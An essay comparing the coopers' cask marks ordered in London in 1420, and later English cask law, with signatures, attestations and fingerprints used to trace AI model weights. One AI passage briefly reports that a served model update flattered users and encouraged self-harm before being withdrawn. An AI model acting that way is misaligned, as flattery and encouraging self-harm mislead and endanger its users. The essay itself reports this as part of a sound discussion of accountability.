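# London coopers' marks of 1420 as a precedent for tracing the origin of AI models

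## What do a marked cask and a signed model have in common?

On 27 January 1420 the mayor and aldermen of London ordered every cooper in the City to keep his own iron mark, register it, and put it only on ale casks of full measure. The order covered barrels of at least 30 gallons and kilderkins of at least 15. It gave casks a maker's mark, a sign that identifies the person answerable for an article. The order survives in the City's letter-books, which the *Calendar of Letter-Books of the City of London* (1909), on British History Online, summarises in English.

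Some developers of artificial intelligence have recently begun to mark their models in a similar way. A trained AI model exists as files, which anyone who has them can copy, alter and pass on under any name. A digital signature attached to those files lets users check their source. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, ties the need for such checks to the growing influence of models on critical decisions. A buyer cannot judge a cask or a model by looking at it, and the mark provides other evidence.

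### Casks and ale

A cooper made watertight casks by heating wooden staves until they would bend, drawing them together with hoops and fitting a flat head at either end. People stored and shipped all kinds of goods in them. *The Company's History*, by the Coopers' Company, the trade's London guild, mentions casks used for food, drink, ammunition and cargo aboard sixteenth-century ships.

Ale was awkward to sell because it did not keep. Brewers made it from malted grain, water and yeast, without hops. *The Citie Calls for Beere* (Burton, 2010) says it lasted little more than a week, while hopped beer lasted for months. London brewers therefore had to sell each batch within days. They sold some of it by the gallon, the pottle (half a gallon) and the quart, in measures that bore an official seal. They sold the rest by the barrel and kilderkin, presumably to the innkeepers, cooks, piebakers and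 petty retailers whom the City's price rules name alongside the brewers. They probably sold by the cask for convenience, since the cask that carried the ale also measured it and nobody had to pour out thirty gallons one at a time.

A buyer could hardly judge a barrel's capacity from the outside. Capacity varies with the cube of a vessel's size, so a barrel only 3.5 per cent smaller in every dimension holds a tenth less, 27 gallons instead of 30. Thicker staves would have the same effect with no outward difference. At the City's price of 1½d. a gallon, the missing ale was worth 4½d., on a barrel worth 3s. 9d. A buyer whose barrel ran out early could not be sure why, because every barrel held sediment, for which the City expected brewers to allow about two gallons. British History Online records that the City's commons complained of ale sold by unjust measure as early as 1408. It also records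 a case involving charcoal in 1419, when officials at the pillory proclaimed a punishment for selling it in undersized sacks.

Bad wood was even harder to detect. In a 1396 petition to the mayor, in British History Online's *Memorials of London and London Life*, the coopers said that some of their number bought old oil and soap casks and remade the wood into ale barrels, which spoiled the ale. They said others made brewing vessels of "false" wood, and that brewers were "oftentimes deceived". The petitioners had an interest in saying so, since they wanted their own wardens to have the right to search rivals' workshops. Still, brewers bought such vessels for their trade, and if they could not tell good timber from bad, the people who drank the ale were unlikely to.

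### Weights and the models made from them

An AI model learns from data by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. The weights determine how the finished model behaves. Large models usually come as many files, according to *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content. The weights and the other files needed to run the model make up a model artefact. A user can learn almost nothing by reading the weights, and Google (2025) calls models an "uninspectable collection of weights" that an attacker can tamper with to serious effect.

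Developers mainly release models either by publishing the weights for anyone to download or by keeping the weights on their own servers and answering requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which users download more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Nobody can withdraw those copies, whereas OpenAI was able to withdraw an update to its served model GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. However, a person who uses a model through an API has no file to check for a mark.

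A barrel left the workshop finished, but developers often use a published model to make another. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new data, commonly to fit it to one task. Merging combines the weights of several models into one. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run. Each of these methods produces a derivative, a model made by changing another model's weights. Distillation instead trains one model on the outputs of another, without copying any weights. As Casper and colleagues observe, an open-weight model may pass through many such stages, often in several countries, which makes it hard to establish who should answer for harm.

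People can also disagree about which models are related. Cisco, the networking company, published a definition with its model-tracing tool that counts two models as sharing provenance only if a causal chain connects their weights. Distillation and exact copying count as links, but resemblance does not. Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights share a name and a design, but neither derives from the other, so Cisco treats them as unrelated. When the evidence is ambiguous, Cisco assumes no relation, reasoning that a false accusation of copying does immediate damage while other checks may still catch a missed link.

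### Signatures, fingerprints and watermarks

A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. Anyone who knows the right hash can therefore check whether a downloaded model is the one its developer published. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes an open-source project that uses hashes this way to detect tampering.

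A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. It links the file to a key, but linking the key to a person or company takes a further step.

An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact, such as what data went into it or which tests it passed. Sharif proposes attestations for a model's training data and deployment, along with signatures on its weights. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, and is not itself a standard. Signing an attestation makes later changes to its wording detectable, but doesn't prevent the signer from lying.

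Developers have to attach a signature or an attestation, and anyone who redistributes the model can leave it off. A fingerprint, by contrast, is a property already present in the model's weights or outputs that helps to show its origin. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers hope to use such evidence to determine, for example, whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another.

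A watermark is a property that someone puts into a model to recognise it later. It may be an odd response to a particular input, or a faint pattern across the weights. Casper and colleagues distinguish these watermarks from those that exist only in the software that generates a model's text, which a user who has a copy of the model can switch off.

Writers on the subject do not keep the terms "watermark" and "fingerprint" apart. Sutton (2025), in *Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining*, describes watermarking a model and calls the result an identifying fingerprint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can get around such methods, but that they are still informative in many cases.

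### Five questions for any mark

A British silver hallmark is a row of separate stamps, each recording a different fact. Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office's *Hallmarking* lists what they are for. One identifies whoever made the piece or sent it in, others give the metal and its purity, another the office that tested it, and another the year. Separate stamps make these facts hard to confuse. With casks and models, it is easy to mistake a mark of one fact for evidence of another, so it helps to separate five things a buyer might want to know.

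1. Who is answerable for the article? A cooper's mark led to a named man in the City's record. A digital signature can lead to a developer, if someone has reliably tied the key to that developer.

2. Is it unchanged? An iron mark is little help, since it stays in the wood if somebody later replaces a stave. This is where hashes and signatures are strongest.

3. Does it meet a standard? London allowed the mark only on full-sized casks, so the mark amounted to the cooper's own word about capacity. An inspection mark, which someone other than the maker adds after a check, is better evidence, and Assay Office London's *Register for Hallmarking* stresses that a hallmark means independent testing. A bare signature on a model involves no standard of any kind. *AI Identity* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf: provenance can prove where an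 agent came from and how its developers built it, but not why it acts as it does.

4. What did the maker make it from? The order of 1420 set a rule for capacity and none for timber. For a model the ingredients are its training data and any earlier models behind it, and the records are often poor. Irons, in *Provenance for a Model You Did Not Train*, cites an audit of February 2026 in which 95.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face lacked the licence text, attribution and provenance records needed to trace them. The figure deserves caution, because Irons promotes a record-keeping product and does not name the auditors. The accompanying argument stands without it: a maker's mark added afterwards is "a claim, not evidence".

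5. Is it the article the buyer is getting? A sound, marked barrel could hold poor ale, and at about the time of the order the City complained that brewers were making an inferior brew to sell outside their houses. In the same way an API provider can advertise one model and run another. Sharif lists the silent substitution of weaker models among the threats that a signing scheme should address.

### Reasoning from casks to models

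Citing the coopers' marks as a precedent for AI is an argument by analogy. Even if the marks did keep London's coopers honest, we can't conclude anything about models unless whatever made the marks work is present in both cases. Scholars seem not to have tested the comparison. It is hard to find any academic study that compares guild marks or hallmarks with marks on a model's weights, and the nearest published pieces come from a law firm and a blog.

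The law firm DLA Piper makes the fuller comparison with hallmarks. *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains a European code on marking the images, sound and text that AI systems produce, not the systems themselves. It compares the provider of an AI system to the assay office that strikes a hallmark, the business that publishes the output to the silversmith, and the public to a shopper checking the mark. Its observation that a lasting mark nobody can read is as useless as one that rubs off applies well to models too. Comparing providers to assay offices is less convincing. DLA Piper says hallmarks are hard to forge because assay offices are independent, but under the code providers mark their own output, much as the cooper of 1420 vouched for his own casks.

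The blogger mantecanaut runs a paid service that vets requests from AI agents. Their essay *The Guild Mark* reduces a guild to a shared standard, a way of attesting that work meets it, and a personal stake for whoever attests. The essay maintains that a guild mark has meaning without legal force. London's coopers illustrate this poorly, because the mayor and aldermen imposed the mark under threat of fines after the brewers, who were the coopers' customers, had petitioned for it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) begins with a related precedent, a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, after which more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. That precedent supports outside inspection and doesn't involve a maker's mark.

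The coopers are a good guide only if the people who mark models have similar incentives, the models' users have similar means of checking, and some authority has a similar power to punish. Whether the incentives are similar depends on who marks the model. A cooper sold his work in one city under a recorded name. A large AI company also has a reputation to lose, but someone who uploads an altered model under an invented name has almost nothing to lose.

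Anyone who doubted a cask's capacity could easily check it without the cooper's help, by filling it from a sealed gallon measure and counting the gallons. Software can check the signature on a model, but this only shows whether the files are the ones somebody signed. No comparable measure exists for whether a model is competent or safe, and testers can only sample its behaviour.

The mayor and aldermen had jurisdiction over every cooper in the City, a few dozen men whose names fit on a page or two of the letter-book. Developers who publish open-weight models, and the far larger number of people who modify them, live under many governments, and no single court has jurisdiction over them all.

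## What did London require of its coopers in 1420?

London's coopers were the first to ask for rules about casks, and they wanted rules about the wood. On 6 April 1396 they petitioned against ale barrels made from old oil and soap casks. Brewers had already sued over bad vessels in the Sheriffs' Courts, but some of the culprits had carried on. The petitioners wanted their wardens, the officers of the trade, to take any bad vessels they found in the workshops to the Guildhall, the seat of the City's government, to be condemned. An offender would pay 6s. 8d. the first time, 13s. 4d. the second and 20s. the third, when he would also spend some days in prison. (Twelve pence, written d., made a shilling, written s., and twenty shillings made a pound.) Half of each fine would go to the City's treasury, called the Chamber, and half to the coopers.

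British History Online prints the petition under the heading "Proposed Ordinance", with no sign that the City granted it. The mayor and aldermen may have hesitated to let this trade police itself. According to the Coopers' Company's history, the Mayor's Court jailed three named coopers and some others in 1298 for agreeing to sell no hoop for less than a penny, when hoops had cost a halfpenny or three farthings. The coopers tried again in July 1409 with a smaller request and succeeded. From then on they could make vessels for liquor only from good, sound wood without "sappe". The word probably means sapwood, the soft outer part of a trunk, although the editor of the City's letter-books (on British History Online) wondered whether it meant saplings. Neither request seems to have addressed how much a cask should hold.

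### A City mark for capacity

According to British History Online's summary, the City's Common Council met on 20 February 1408 and heard a complaint of unjust measure from the commons, who bought the ale. The Council ordered the deputy of the Chamberlain, the City's treasurer, to mark barrels and other measures at the Guildhall so that anyone could readily see how much each held.

With this inspection mark, a City officer who had neither made the cask nor meant to sell ale in it vouched for its capacity in gallons. The mark did not identify anyone in the trade, so a buyer who found a marked barrel short could not have learned from it who was to blame.

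It must also have been a nuisance to obtain, since brewers presumably had to cart their empty casks to the Guildhall and wait while somebody measured them. A list the City drew up in the winter of 1419–20 includes about 290 brewers. If each kept only twenty casks, the deputy had nearly 6,000 to deal with.

The order does not seem to have worked, because that same winter the Common Council renewed it and added penalties. The council was also trying to stop brewers and other sellers from charging 3d., 4d. or even 5d. for a gallon of best ale, when the legal maximum on their own premises was 2d. Some sellers poured it into "hanaps", or drinking cups, instead of sealed measures. Offenders were to forfeit their ale and vessels and go to prison, and informers were to receive half of whatever the City seized. The mayor and aldermen could soften the ordinance if it proved too harsh.

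### The brewers' petition

The mayor was Richard Whittington, the Dick Whittington of the pantomime, a rich mercer (a dealer in fine cloth) in his last term. Metcalfe's *William Porlond Clerk to the Craft and Fraternity of Brewers of London* says that he disliked the brewers and fined them £20 for apparently driving up the price of malt. It also says that in July 1422 a later mayor ordered the brewers' four masters into custody over the price of ale, but the City's common clerk told them to go home, explaining that the judgement was only meant to please Whittington. Both stories come from the account book of Porlond, who worked for the brewers and was hardly neutral. Still, the brewers must have expected little sympathy from Whittington when they petitioned him on 18 January 1420.

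The brewers asked the City to make all coopers swear to examine the barrels and kilderkins of "brewers and other customers". Each cooper would record his own mark before the mayor and aldermen. He would break up the casks he found false and put his mark on the true ones, but not on any cask below the minimum sizes that the City later adopted. The brewers also wanted to charge 2d. a gallon for ale sold outside their houses, and to have their own masters supervise the measures.

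The brewers, who were the coopers' customers, therefore suggested to the mayor that every cooper have a personal, registered mark. This suited the brewers well because a cooper could examine casks at the brewery, sparing the brewer a trip to the Guildhall, and the cooper would be blamed if a marked cask later turned out to be short. There is no sign that anybody consulted the coopers, although the two trades knew each other. Metcalfe notes that the coopers had hired the brewers' hall in 1418.

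The mayor and aldermen refused the higher price. They did let the brewers' masters supervise the measures, and they replaced prison and forfeiture with a fine at their own discretion, provided that brewers and other sellers used full, sealed measures. They accepted the plan for the coopers on the condition that brewers who used unmarked casks would face the same penalty as coopers, and that brewers would give customers the rebate for dregs. A buyer could therefore expect to pay for about 28 of a barrel's 30 gallons.

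### Maker or checker?

Under the brewers' plan, a cooper would examine his customers' casks and put his own mark on any that were true, including barrels from other workshops, some of them years old. On those barrels the mark would mean that he had checked the cask, whereas people usually take a cooper's mark to mean that he made it.

Some marks must have had that meaning in practice. Once brewers faced a fine for selling ale in unmarked casks, they needed marks on the casks they already owned, and some of the coopers who had built these would have died or left the City. Casks from outside London posed the same problem, because their makers had no mark on the City's record. Unless the brewers discarded all these casks, London coopers had to vouch for casks they had not made.

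A cooper who built a new barrel would naturally mark it himself, and then the mark meant both things. This is closer to how other trades used marks. According to L. F. Salzman's 1913 history, on Project Gutenberg, medieval authorities ordered craftsmen including weavers, fullers, hatters, metal workers, tile-makers and bakers to put private marks on their goods, so that bad work could be traced to whoever had done it.

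So the same iron served as a maker's mark on some casks and as an inspection mark on others, and a buyer had no obvious way to tell which he was looking at. This hardly mattered if the cask was too small, because the mark identified the man who had vouched for its capacity, whether or not he had built it. The mark was less help to a customer whose ale tasted of soap, since the cooper who marked the barrel might not have chosen the wood. He may have had some duty to check the wood as well, since the brewers wanted coopers to break up "false" casks, and in 1396 the coopers had called bad timber false too. But the only test the City is known to have set in 1420 was the number of gallons.

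The cooper was a less independent checker than the Chamberlain's deputy because the brewers were his customers, and a brewer who sold short barrels as full ones stood to gain from a lenient examination. But relying on coopers gave the City several dozen people it could fine by name.

### The ordinance of 27 January

The mayor and aldermen made their ordinance nine days after the petition, and they presented it as a revival of the order of 1408. British History Online summarises its terms:

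- A cooper within the liberty of London, the area under the City's jurisdiction, owed £10 to the Chamber if he had no iron mark on record.
- He owed 40s., for the use of the Commonalty, the general body of citizens, if he marked a barrel of less than 30 gallons or a kilderkin of less than 15.
- A brewer who sold ale in barrels or kilderkins without a cooper's registered mark was liable to the same penalty of 40s.
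- Coopers who lived in the City had 14 days to present their iron marks to the court, which gave them until about 10 February.

These terms required a cooper to have a registered mark and to keep it off undersized casks, but strictly speaking they did not require him to mark any particular cask. The pressure to mark casks came from the brewers, who could not safely sell ale in unmarked ones.

The fine for marking a short barrel was forty shillings, and the fine for having no registered mark was five times that. By Metcalfe's figures, forty shillings was a year's salary for the clerk Porlond in 1420, so a cooper who stayed off the register risked five years of a clerk's pay. The larger fine makes some sense, because the City could not collect the smaller one unless it knew whose mark was on the barrel.

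The ordinance set a minimum size and apparently no maximum. A cooper could mark a 33-gallon barrel, and the brewer who filled it and charged for 30 gallons would bear the loss.

The summary of 27 January omits both the oath and the duty to break up false casks, although the mayor and aldermen had just agreed to the brewers' request for both. They may have considered these settled, or they may have dropped them. It is also unclear whether a cooper owed 40s. for each short cask or for each conviction, and whether the Chamberlain's deputy went on marking casks at the Guildhall. Readers can find more detail in James Firth's *Coopers' Company, London. Historical memoranda, charters, documents and extracts* (1848), which prints the ordinance on pages 9 and 10 and reproduces eight of the marks. Firth knew the trade's records well and had been Master of the Coopers' Company the year before.

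The entry is dated 27 January 1419–20 in the printed edition of the letter-books, which is January 1420 by modern reckoning. It belongs to the seventh year of Henry V's reign, which ran from 21 March 1419 to 20 March 1420. In England at that time the number of the year changed on 25 March, the feast of the Annunciation, so Londoners would have counted this January as part of 1419. The editor printed both years to avoid confusion. In the same pages, an entry for 23 March has the double date, while one for 28 March is dated simply 1420.

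### Forty-six marks

The City's clerk recorded the coopers' names and the shapes of their marks. The list contains 46 marks, beginning with John Golenge's and ending with Simon atte Welle's. It has 48 names because two of the marks passed to a second cooper.

Nobody knows whether these were all the coopers in the City, though a £10 fine gave coopers a good reason to come forward. Brewers outnumbered them by about six to one. The names John Sherman and Simon atte Welle also appear on the brewers' list. These may be different people with the same names, but if they are the same two men, they could certify the casks in which they sold their own ale.

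On 21 June 1420 William Wright and "John Sheman" took an oath as masters of a trade whose name is left blank in the record. The trade may well have been the coopers', since a William Wryght and a John Sherman are among the registered coopers. If so, the coopers had sworn officers within five months of the ordinance, two years before the date given in the Coopers' Company's chronology.

Two of the marks changed hands. The list shows that William Wryght's mark passed to Thomas Pleystow but does not give the date. The City transferred Thomas Turnour's mark to John Hwet in February 1440, after Turnour's death and twenty years after the original registration.

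A mark could pass from one cooper to another, so it did not identify one man for all time. The Coopers' Company describes the marks as "unique to each individual", which may be true of any single moment, since nothing in the list suggests that two coopers used the same mark at once. But a barrel with Turnour's mark could have come from Turnour in 1425 or from Hwet in 1445, and there is no sign that the irons carried a date. To find the man responsible, an official had to know roughly when the cask was marked and then look up who held the mark in that year. He could do this for Turnour and Hwet, but for Wryght and Pleystow he would have needed other evidence, such as a neighbour's memory. Any register of identifying marks that can change hands, including cryptographic keys, has to record the date of each transfer.

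The reason for the transfers is unknown. A successor may have taken over a workshop with its tools, including the iron. He may also have wanted a mark that brewers already trusted. In that case, the mark had become something like a brand, and customers may have cared more about the workshop than about who ran it.

Turnour's transfer shows that the City was still updating the list of 1420 two decades later. By then it had another list, which appears among entries from the early 1430s in the next letter-book, also on British History Online. This list has 47 entries, and a clerk noted beside Simon Leem's that he had died. William Swift's is the only name on both lists, so the newer one probably added coopers to the register rather than replacing the older one. This would also explain why the wardens of 1439, whom the Coopers' Company names as William Downinge and John Browne, match names on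 the list of 1420 but none on the later one.

A third list, on British History Online, has 30 names from about 1472 to 1503. One is a woman's, Agnes Asser. She may have been a widow who kept her husband's workshop going and perhaps used his mark, but the entry gives only her name.

All three lists belonged to the City. The Company's own mark books survive only from the sixteenth century, and its histories sometimes confuse the City's records with the Company's. The Company's chronology dates "the first record of a cooper's mark" to 1495, which is 75 years too late unless the compiler meant only the Company's papers.

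### A rule for London's ale

Short accounts of the ordinance tend to make it sound broader than it was. The Coopers' Company states in a timeline on its website that from 1420 coopers had to mark "their casks" with a unique iron stamp. Readers can easily take this to mean every cask, or even every cask in England.

The heading in the letter-book mentions only barrels and kilderkins, and brewers were the only sellers who faced a penalty for using unmarked ones. A vintner with an unmarked tun of wine, or a fishmonger with an unmarked barrel of herring, did not break this ordinance. It was meant to ensure that people who paid for a barrel of ale got a full barrel.

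The mayor and aldermen of London had no authority over the rest of the country, where each town regulated its own crafts. At Coventry in 1421, according to Salzman's history on Project Gutenberg, the mayor and councillors called in the wardens of the crafts with their rules, kept those they judged good and lawful, and threw out the rest. The ORB, an online reference work on the Middle Ages, has a town ordinance of March 1446, apparently from Lynn in Norfolk, that put the local coopers under the mayor's supervision. It fixed the barrel at 30 gallons, as in London, but for herring as well as beer, and the clause contains nothing about marks. Parliament extended the duty to mark casks in 1531, more than a century after the City's ordinance.

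## How were coopers' marks enforced after 1420?

The brewers had most to fear from the ordinance of 1420, since they owed 40s. if they sold ale in unmarked casks. Their clerk, William Porlond, was keeping his account book when the rule was new. He explains on the first page of *The Brewers' Book, Part 1, 1418–25* (Porlond, 2024) that he started it "to have cognizance of all the things done" in the trade. He probably would have noticed the fine, which was as large as his yearly salary.

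The fines that Metcalfe describes from the book seem to be of a different kind. Brewers paid them for selling "foreign" ale, probably ale from outside the City, and for using unsealed vessels. Metcalfe does not say what the vessels were, but they were probably the gallon, pottle and quart measures that had to be sealed, not casks. In 1424–5 the Chamberlain returned 9s. 1½d. of the money to the brewers, who put it towards repairs to their almshouse. Even if that was only a quarter of the fines, they came to 36s. 6d. in all, less than the penalty for one offence with unmarked casks, which also suggests that the fines were not for casks.

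There is no clear case of a fine over a cooper's mark from the first few years. The brewers may have obeyed, or the mayor and aldermen may have lost interest once Whittington left office. The lack of a clear case in Porlond's book would be stronger evidence if the book were complete. The Brewers' Company's *Hot off the Press! Part 2* (2026) mentions a gap between 1425 and 1429, and Metcalfe thinks that other leaves may have been lost later.

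According to the longer of two chronologies published by the Coopers' Company, the coopers' wardens petitioned the mayor and aldermen for another ordinance in 1428, and the trade petitioned again in 1440.

### The burning at Cheapside

In 1457 the mayor and aldermen ordered the burning of all vessels made from inferior wood. In the wardens' first recorded search, in 1464, they seized sixty casks (barrels, kilderkins and firkins) intended for herring. The casks were burned in front of the mayor at the Standard, a water conduit in Cheapside. Cheapside was the City's main market street, so many others must have seen the fire too.

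The search shows that the wardens could find bad casks and have them destroyed. It is poor evidence about marks, because the ordinance of 1420 covered ale casks and the seized casks were for fish. The Coopers' Company gives no reason for the seizure, but bad wood is a reasonable guess given the ordinance of 1457.

Another possibility is that the sixty burnt casks came from a herring case of the same year. Sharpe's *Folios 21-31* (1912), part of the printed summary of the City's letter-books, records that on 27 March 1464 the mayor and aldermen found that William Heyman had packed old herring in with new. Heyman was a merchant of the Hanse, the league of north German trading towns. They fined him £20 and gave five lasts of his fish to the prisoners in Newgate and Ludgate. A last of herring was usually twelve barrels, so five lasts would have filled sixty. The match may be a coincidence, especially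 as some of the burnt casks were smaller sizes, and the summary of his case doesn't mention a fire. But if the casks were his, the offence was in the packing, and the burning would be little evidence of how anyone policed coopers.

### From forty shillings to twenty pence

Better evidence comes from a fine that the City reduced. On 16 April 1488 the wardens brought the mayor and aldermen a set of ordinances for the trade, and the court approved them. Sharpe's *Folios 241* (1912), from the same summary, notes that one clause fined coopers 40s. a barrel for using unmarked and unlawful barrels. In 1491 the City cut the fine to 20d., a twenty-fourth of the original. (Firth prints the ordinances of 1488 in full.)

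People seldom change a penalty that is never enforced, so some coopers had probably paid the 40s. fine or had reason to fear it. The cut to 20d. also suggests that 40s. was too harsh to be useful. Parliament later capped the price of a new ale barrel at 16d., and 40s. would have bought thirty barrels at that price. A fine of 20d. was a little more than the price of one barrel, so a court could impose it on an ordinary tradesman without ruining him.

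Other London trades also received rules about marks in 1488. In June the wax chandlers obtained a rule that a member could use only the mark that the master and wardens had impressed in wax and recorded in an indenture with the owner's name. This system of registered makers' marks was much like the coopers'. Marks on leather showed the result of an inspection instead. In April the Common Council had ordered all tanned leather for sale in the City to be taken to Leadenhall, where seven men from three leather-working trades were to examine it and use iron marks to distinguish well-tanned hides from "falsely" tanned ones.

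On 29 April 1501 Henry VII granted the coopers a charter, which made them a corporation with a master and two wardens. According to the Coopers' Company's history, they needed a charter to inherit property in Basinghall Street from John Baker, a former warden who died in 1490. His wife was to have the use of it for life, and the coopers had to obtain the charter within ten years of her death. They got the property and apparently built their first hall there. Sharpe's *Flyleaf, folios 1-10* (1912) also lists a John Baker among the coopers whose marks the City recorded between about 1472 and 1503. If he is the same man, a warden who inspected other coopers' casks had a registered mark of his own, and he would have known most of the people he inspected.

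### The Act of 1531

Parliament made marking beer and ale casks a national duty in the statute cited as 23 Henry VIII, chapter 4. The statute appears in *Anno XXIII. Henrici Octavi*, the printed acts of a session that opened on 15 January 1532 by modern reckoning, though historians usually keep the older date of 1531.

The preamble accuses brewers of making their own barrels, kilderkins and firkins, and making them too small, to the harm of the king's subjects and "the destruction of the poor craft or mystery of coupers". The coopers evidently had support in Parliament, or at least helped with the drafting. The complaint also casts some doubt on how strictly the City enforced the London ordinance, since strict enforcement would have stopped London brewers from selling ale in home-made casks unless a cooper had marked them. But the preamble concerned the whole realm, and the ordinance had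 never covered beer, which had since become common.

Parliament's remedy began by banning anyone who brewed beer or ale for sale from making casks for it or having servants make them. Brewers had to buy casks from working coopers, although a beer brewer could keep one or two coopers on the premises, and an ale brewer one, to hoop and mend them.

Coopers had to use good, seasoned wood, and each had to put "his proper mark" on every vessel he made for beer or ale. The London ordinance had punished a cooper for marking a short barrel, but apparently not for leaving a good one unmarked. Now the duty to mark applied to each cask. Parliament also fixed the sizes:

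- A beer barrel held 36 gallons, a beer kilderkin 18 and a beer firkin 9.
- An ale barrel held 32 gallons, an ale kilderkin 16 and an ale firkin 8.

The ale barrel was two gallons larger than London's minimum of 1420. A cooper could still make other sizes if he marked the true number of gallons on the outside. He could charge at most 9d. for a beer barrel and 16d. for an ale barrel. It is unclear why the smaller ale barrel had the higher maximum price.

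From the following Lammas, 1 August, brewers could sell beer and ale within the realm only in casks that a cooper had made and marked. Mayors and other head officers set the price of the drink in towns, and justices of the peace did so elsewhere. Most penalties applied per vessel, so they added up quickly for anyone who broke the rules with many vessels.

| Offence | Penalty for each vessel |
|---|---|
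| A brewer makes casks | 3s. 4d. |
| A cooper omits his mark, makes a defective cask or overcharges for it | 3s. 4d. |
| A brewer sells drink in an unlawful cask or above the set price | 6s. for a barrel, 3s. 4d. for a kilderkin, 2s. for a firkin |
| A search finds a cask short of its proper measure | 12d. from the owner, and seizure of the cask |
| Anyone shrinks a cask by taking out its head or a stave | 3s. 4d., burning of the cask, and further punishment at the discretion of the head officer |

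In most of these cases, half of the money went to the king and half to whoever sued for it, so any drinker, rival brewer or disgruntled servant could bring a case. Parliament also made these suits harder to avoid by removing some traditional defences. A defendant could not "wage his law", which meant swearing on oath that he owed nothing and bringing neighbours to swear that they believed him, and could not delay the case with formal excuses for absence. Half of 3s. 4d. was only 1s. 8d., hardly worth a lawsuit over one barrel. But if a brewer had sold a hundred barrels in unlawful casks, an informer's share at 3s. a barrel would have come to £15.

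The wardens of the London coopers received the power to search for and measure casks for ale, beer and soap in the City, its suburbs, and two miles beyond the suburbs. An officer of the mayor had to go with them. When a cask held its proper measure, the wardens marked it with the T-shaped cross of St Anthony and collected a farthing (a quarter of a penny) from its owner or maker. They could keep the cask until somebody paid. A cask that failed could be corrected, marked with its true capacity, or burnt. In towns without wardens of coopers, the mayor, sheriff, bailiff, constable or other head officer had the same powers.

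The Act also covered soap makers. Their barrels had to hold at least 32 gallons, the capacity of an ale barrel, and weigh no more than 26 pounds when empty, presumably because customers bought soap by weight and a heavy cask made the soap seem heavier. If a dishonest cooper turned an old soap cask into an ale barrel, a practice the petitioners of 1396 had complained of, a warden could measure it, find it full-sized and miss the fraud.

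Parliament attached a schedule to the Act, and much of it looks like concessions to the ale brewers. It let them keep delivering ale to royal and noble households in larger vessels, such as butts and hogsheads, and forbade searchers to empty a cask to measure it if this made the ale worse. Some searchers must have been doing this already, or the brewers expected them to. A full cask is awkward to measure because the simplest test is to empty it and count the gallons needed to refill it.

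### Two marks on one cask

After the Act, a sound beer barrel in London was supposed to have both a cooper's mark and St Anthony's cross. Each cooper had his own mark and put it on the cask when he made it, before anyone else had checked the work. The mark showed whom to fine if the cask was bad. The cross was the same on every cask and showed that the wardens had measured that cask and found it full-sized.

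A buyer needed both marks, the cooper's to know who was responsible for the cask and the cross to know that someone had measured it. The wardens had to check that a cask was properly marked as well as properly sized. In London in 1420, by contrast, a mark from the same iron might have meant either that a cooper had made the cask or only that he had checked it.

The wardens were more independent than a cooper vouching for his own barrel, although they were still coopers judging coopers, and the mayor's officer was there to watch them. They earned a farthing for each cask they measured and passed, which rewarded speed, since they would have had to mark 1,920 casks to collect 40s. They earned no fee for a short cask, but they still had a reason to catch one. A warden who sued for the 12d. penalty himself could presumably keep 6d., as much as the fee for twenty-four casks.

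Neither mark protected buyers if someone later altered the cask. Suppose a barrel had twenty equal staves and a brewer took one out, tightened the hoops and fitted smaller heads. The barrel would be 5 per cent narrower and would hold nearly 10 per cent less, about 29 gallons instead of 32. Unless he had removed the marked stave, the cooper's mark and the cross would still be there and would mislead the buyer. Parliament therefore made the alteration itself an offence and had the cask burnt. The penalty applied to whoever altered the cask, because otherwise the blame would naturally fall on the cooper whose mark it bore.

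An AI developer's signature on a set of weights serves some of the same purposes as a cooper's mark, while an attestation from an outside tester is closer to St Anthony's cross.

Parliament's statute required every cooper in England to have his own mark but did not require anyone to register it. London already had lists of coopers and their marks. In a small town, everyone may have known the local cooper's mark without a list, but a barrel that travelled to another county could carry a mark that nobody there recognised.

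### Sealers, mark books and butter

In 1531 the Coopers' Company appointed a "Sealer" to do the marking. Its history calls him "a familiar, if unpopular, visitor to all cooperages", probably unpopular because he charged for using his branding iron.

The Company also kept its own mark books. London Metropolitan Archives' *Worshipful Company of Coopers of London*, a catalogue of the Company's records, describes them as alphabetical lists of only those members who practised the trade, with a drawing of each mark. A clerk who knew a cooper's name could easily find his mark, but a warden trying to identify the maker of a short barrel would have had to look through the drawings until he found a match. The books show that registration continued, but not how often anyone used them to trace a bad cask.

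In 1664 the Company ordered that only the wardens or their deputies could keep the seals for marking casks. Its chronology gives no reason, but perhaps the seals had been passing through too many hands or somebody had misused one. Either way, the precaution made sense, because a thief could use the wardens' seal to make any cask look as if it had passed inspection, while a stolen cooper's iron could get only that cooper into trouble.

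Two years later the Great Fire destroyed the Company's hall. The wardens and the clerk had moved the plate and records to the upper warden's house the day before, which may be why the old mark books survived.

The *Packing of Butter Act 1662* required a different kind of mark. Anyone who packed butter for sale had to use a cask of sound, dry, well-seasoned timber and mark it with its empty weight. He had to soak the cask in water before weighing it. Otherwise, a buyer who subtracted the marked weight from the total would have paid the price of butter for water absorbed by the wood. Once the cask was full, the packer had to brand it with his first initial and full surname. The penalty was 10s. for every hundredweight of butter.

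The butter brand identified the person who filled the cask, not the cooper who built it. A buyer who could read could understand the surname on it in any market in the country without a register, whereas a cooper's mark was a device that meant little without the list in London. A common surname with one initial could still fit several farmers, and the section on marking did not require them to record their brands anywhere.

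### Enforced for centuries?

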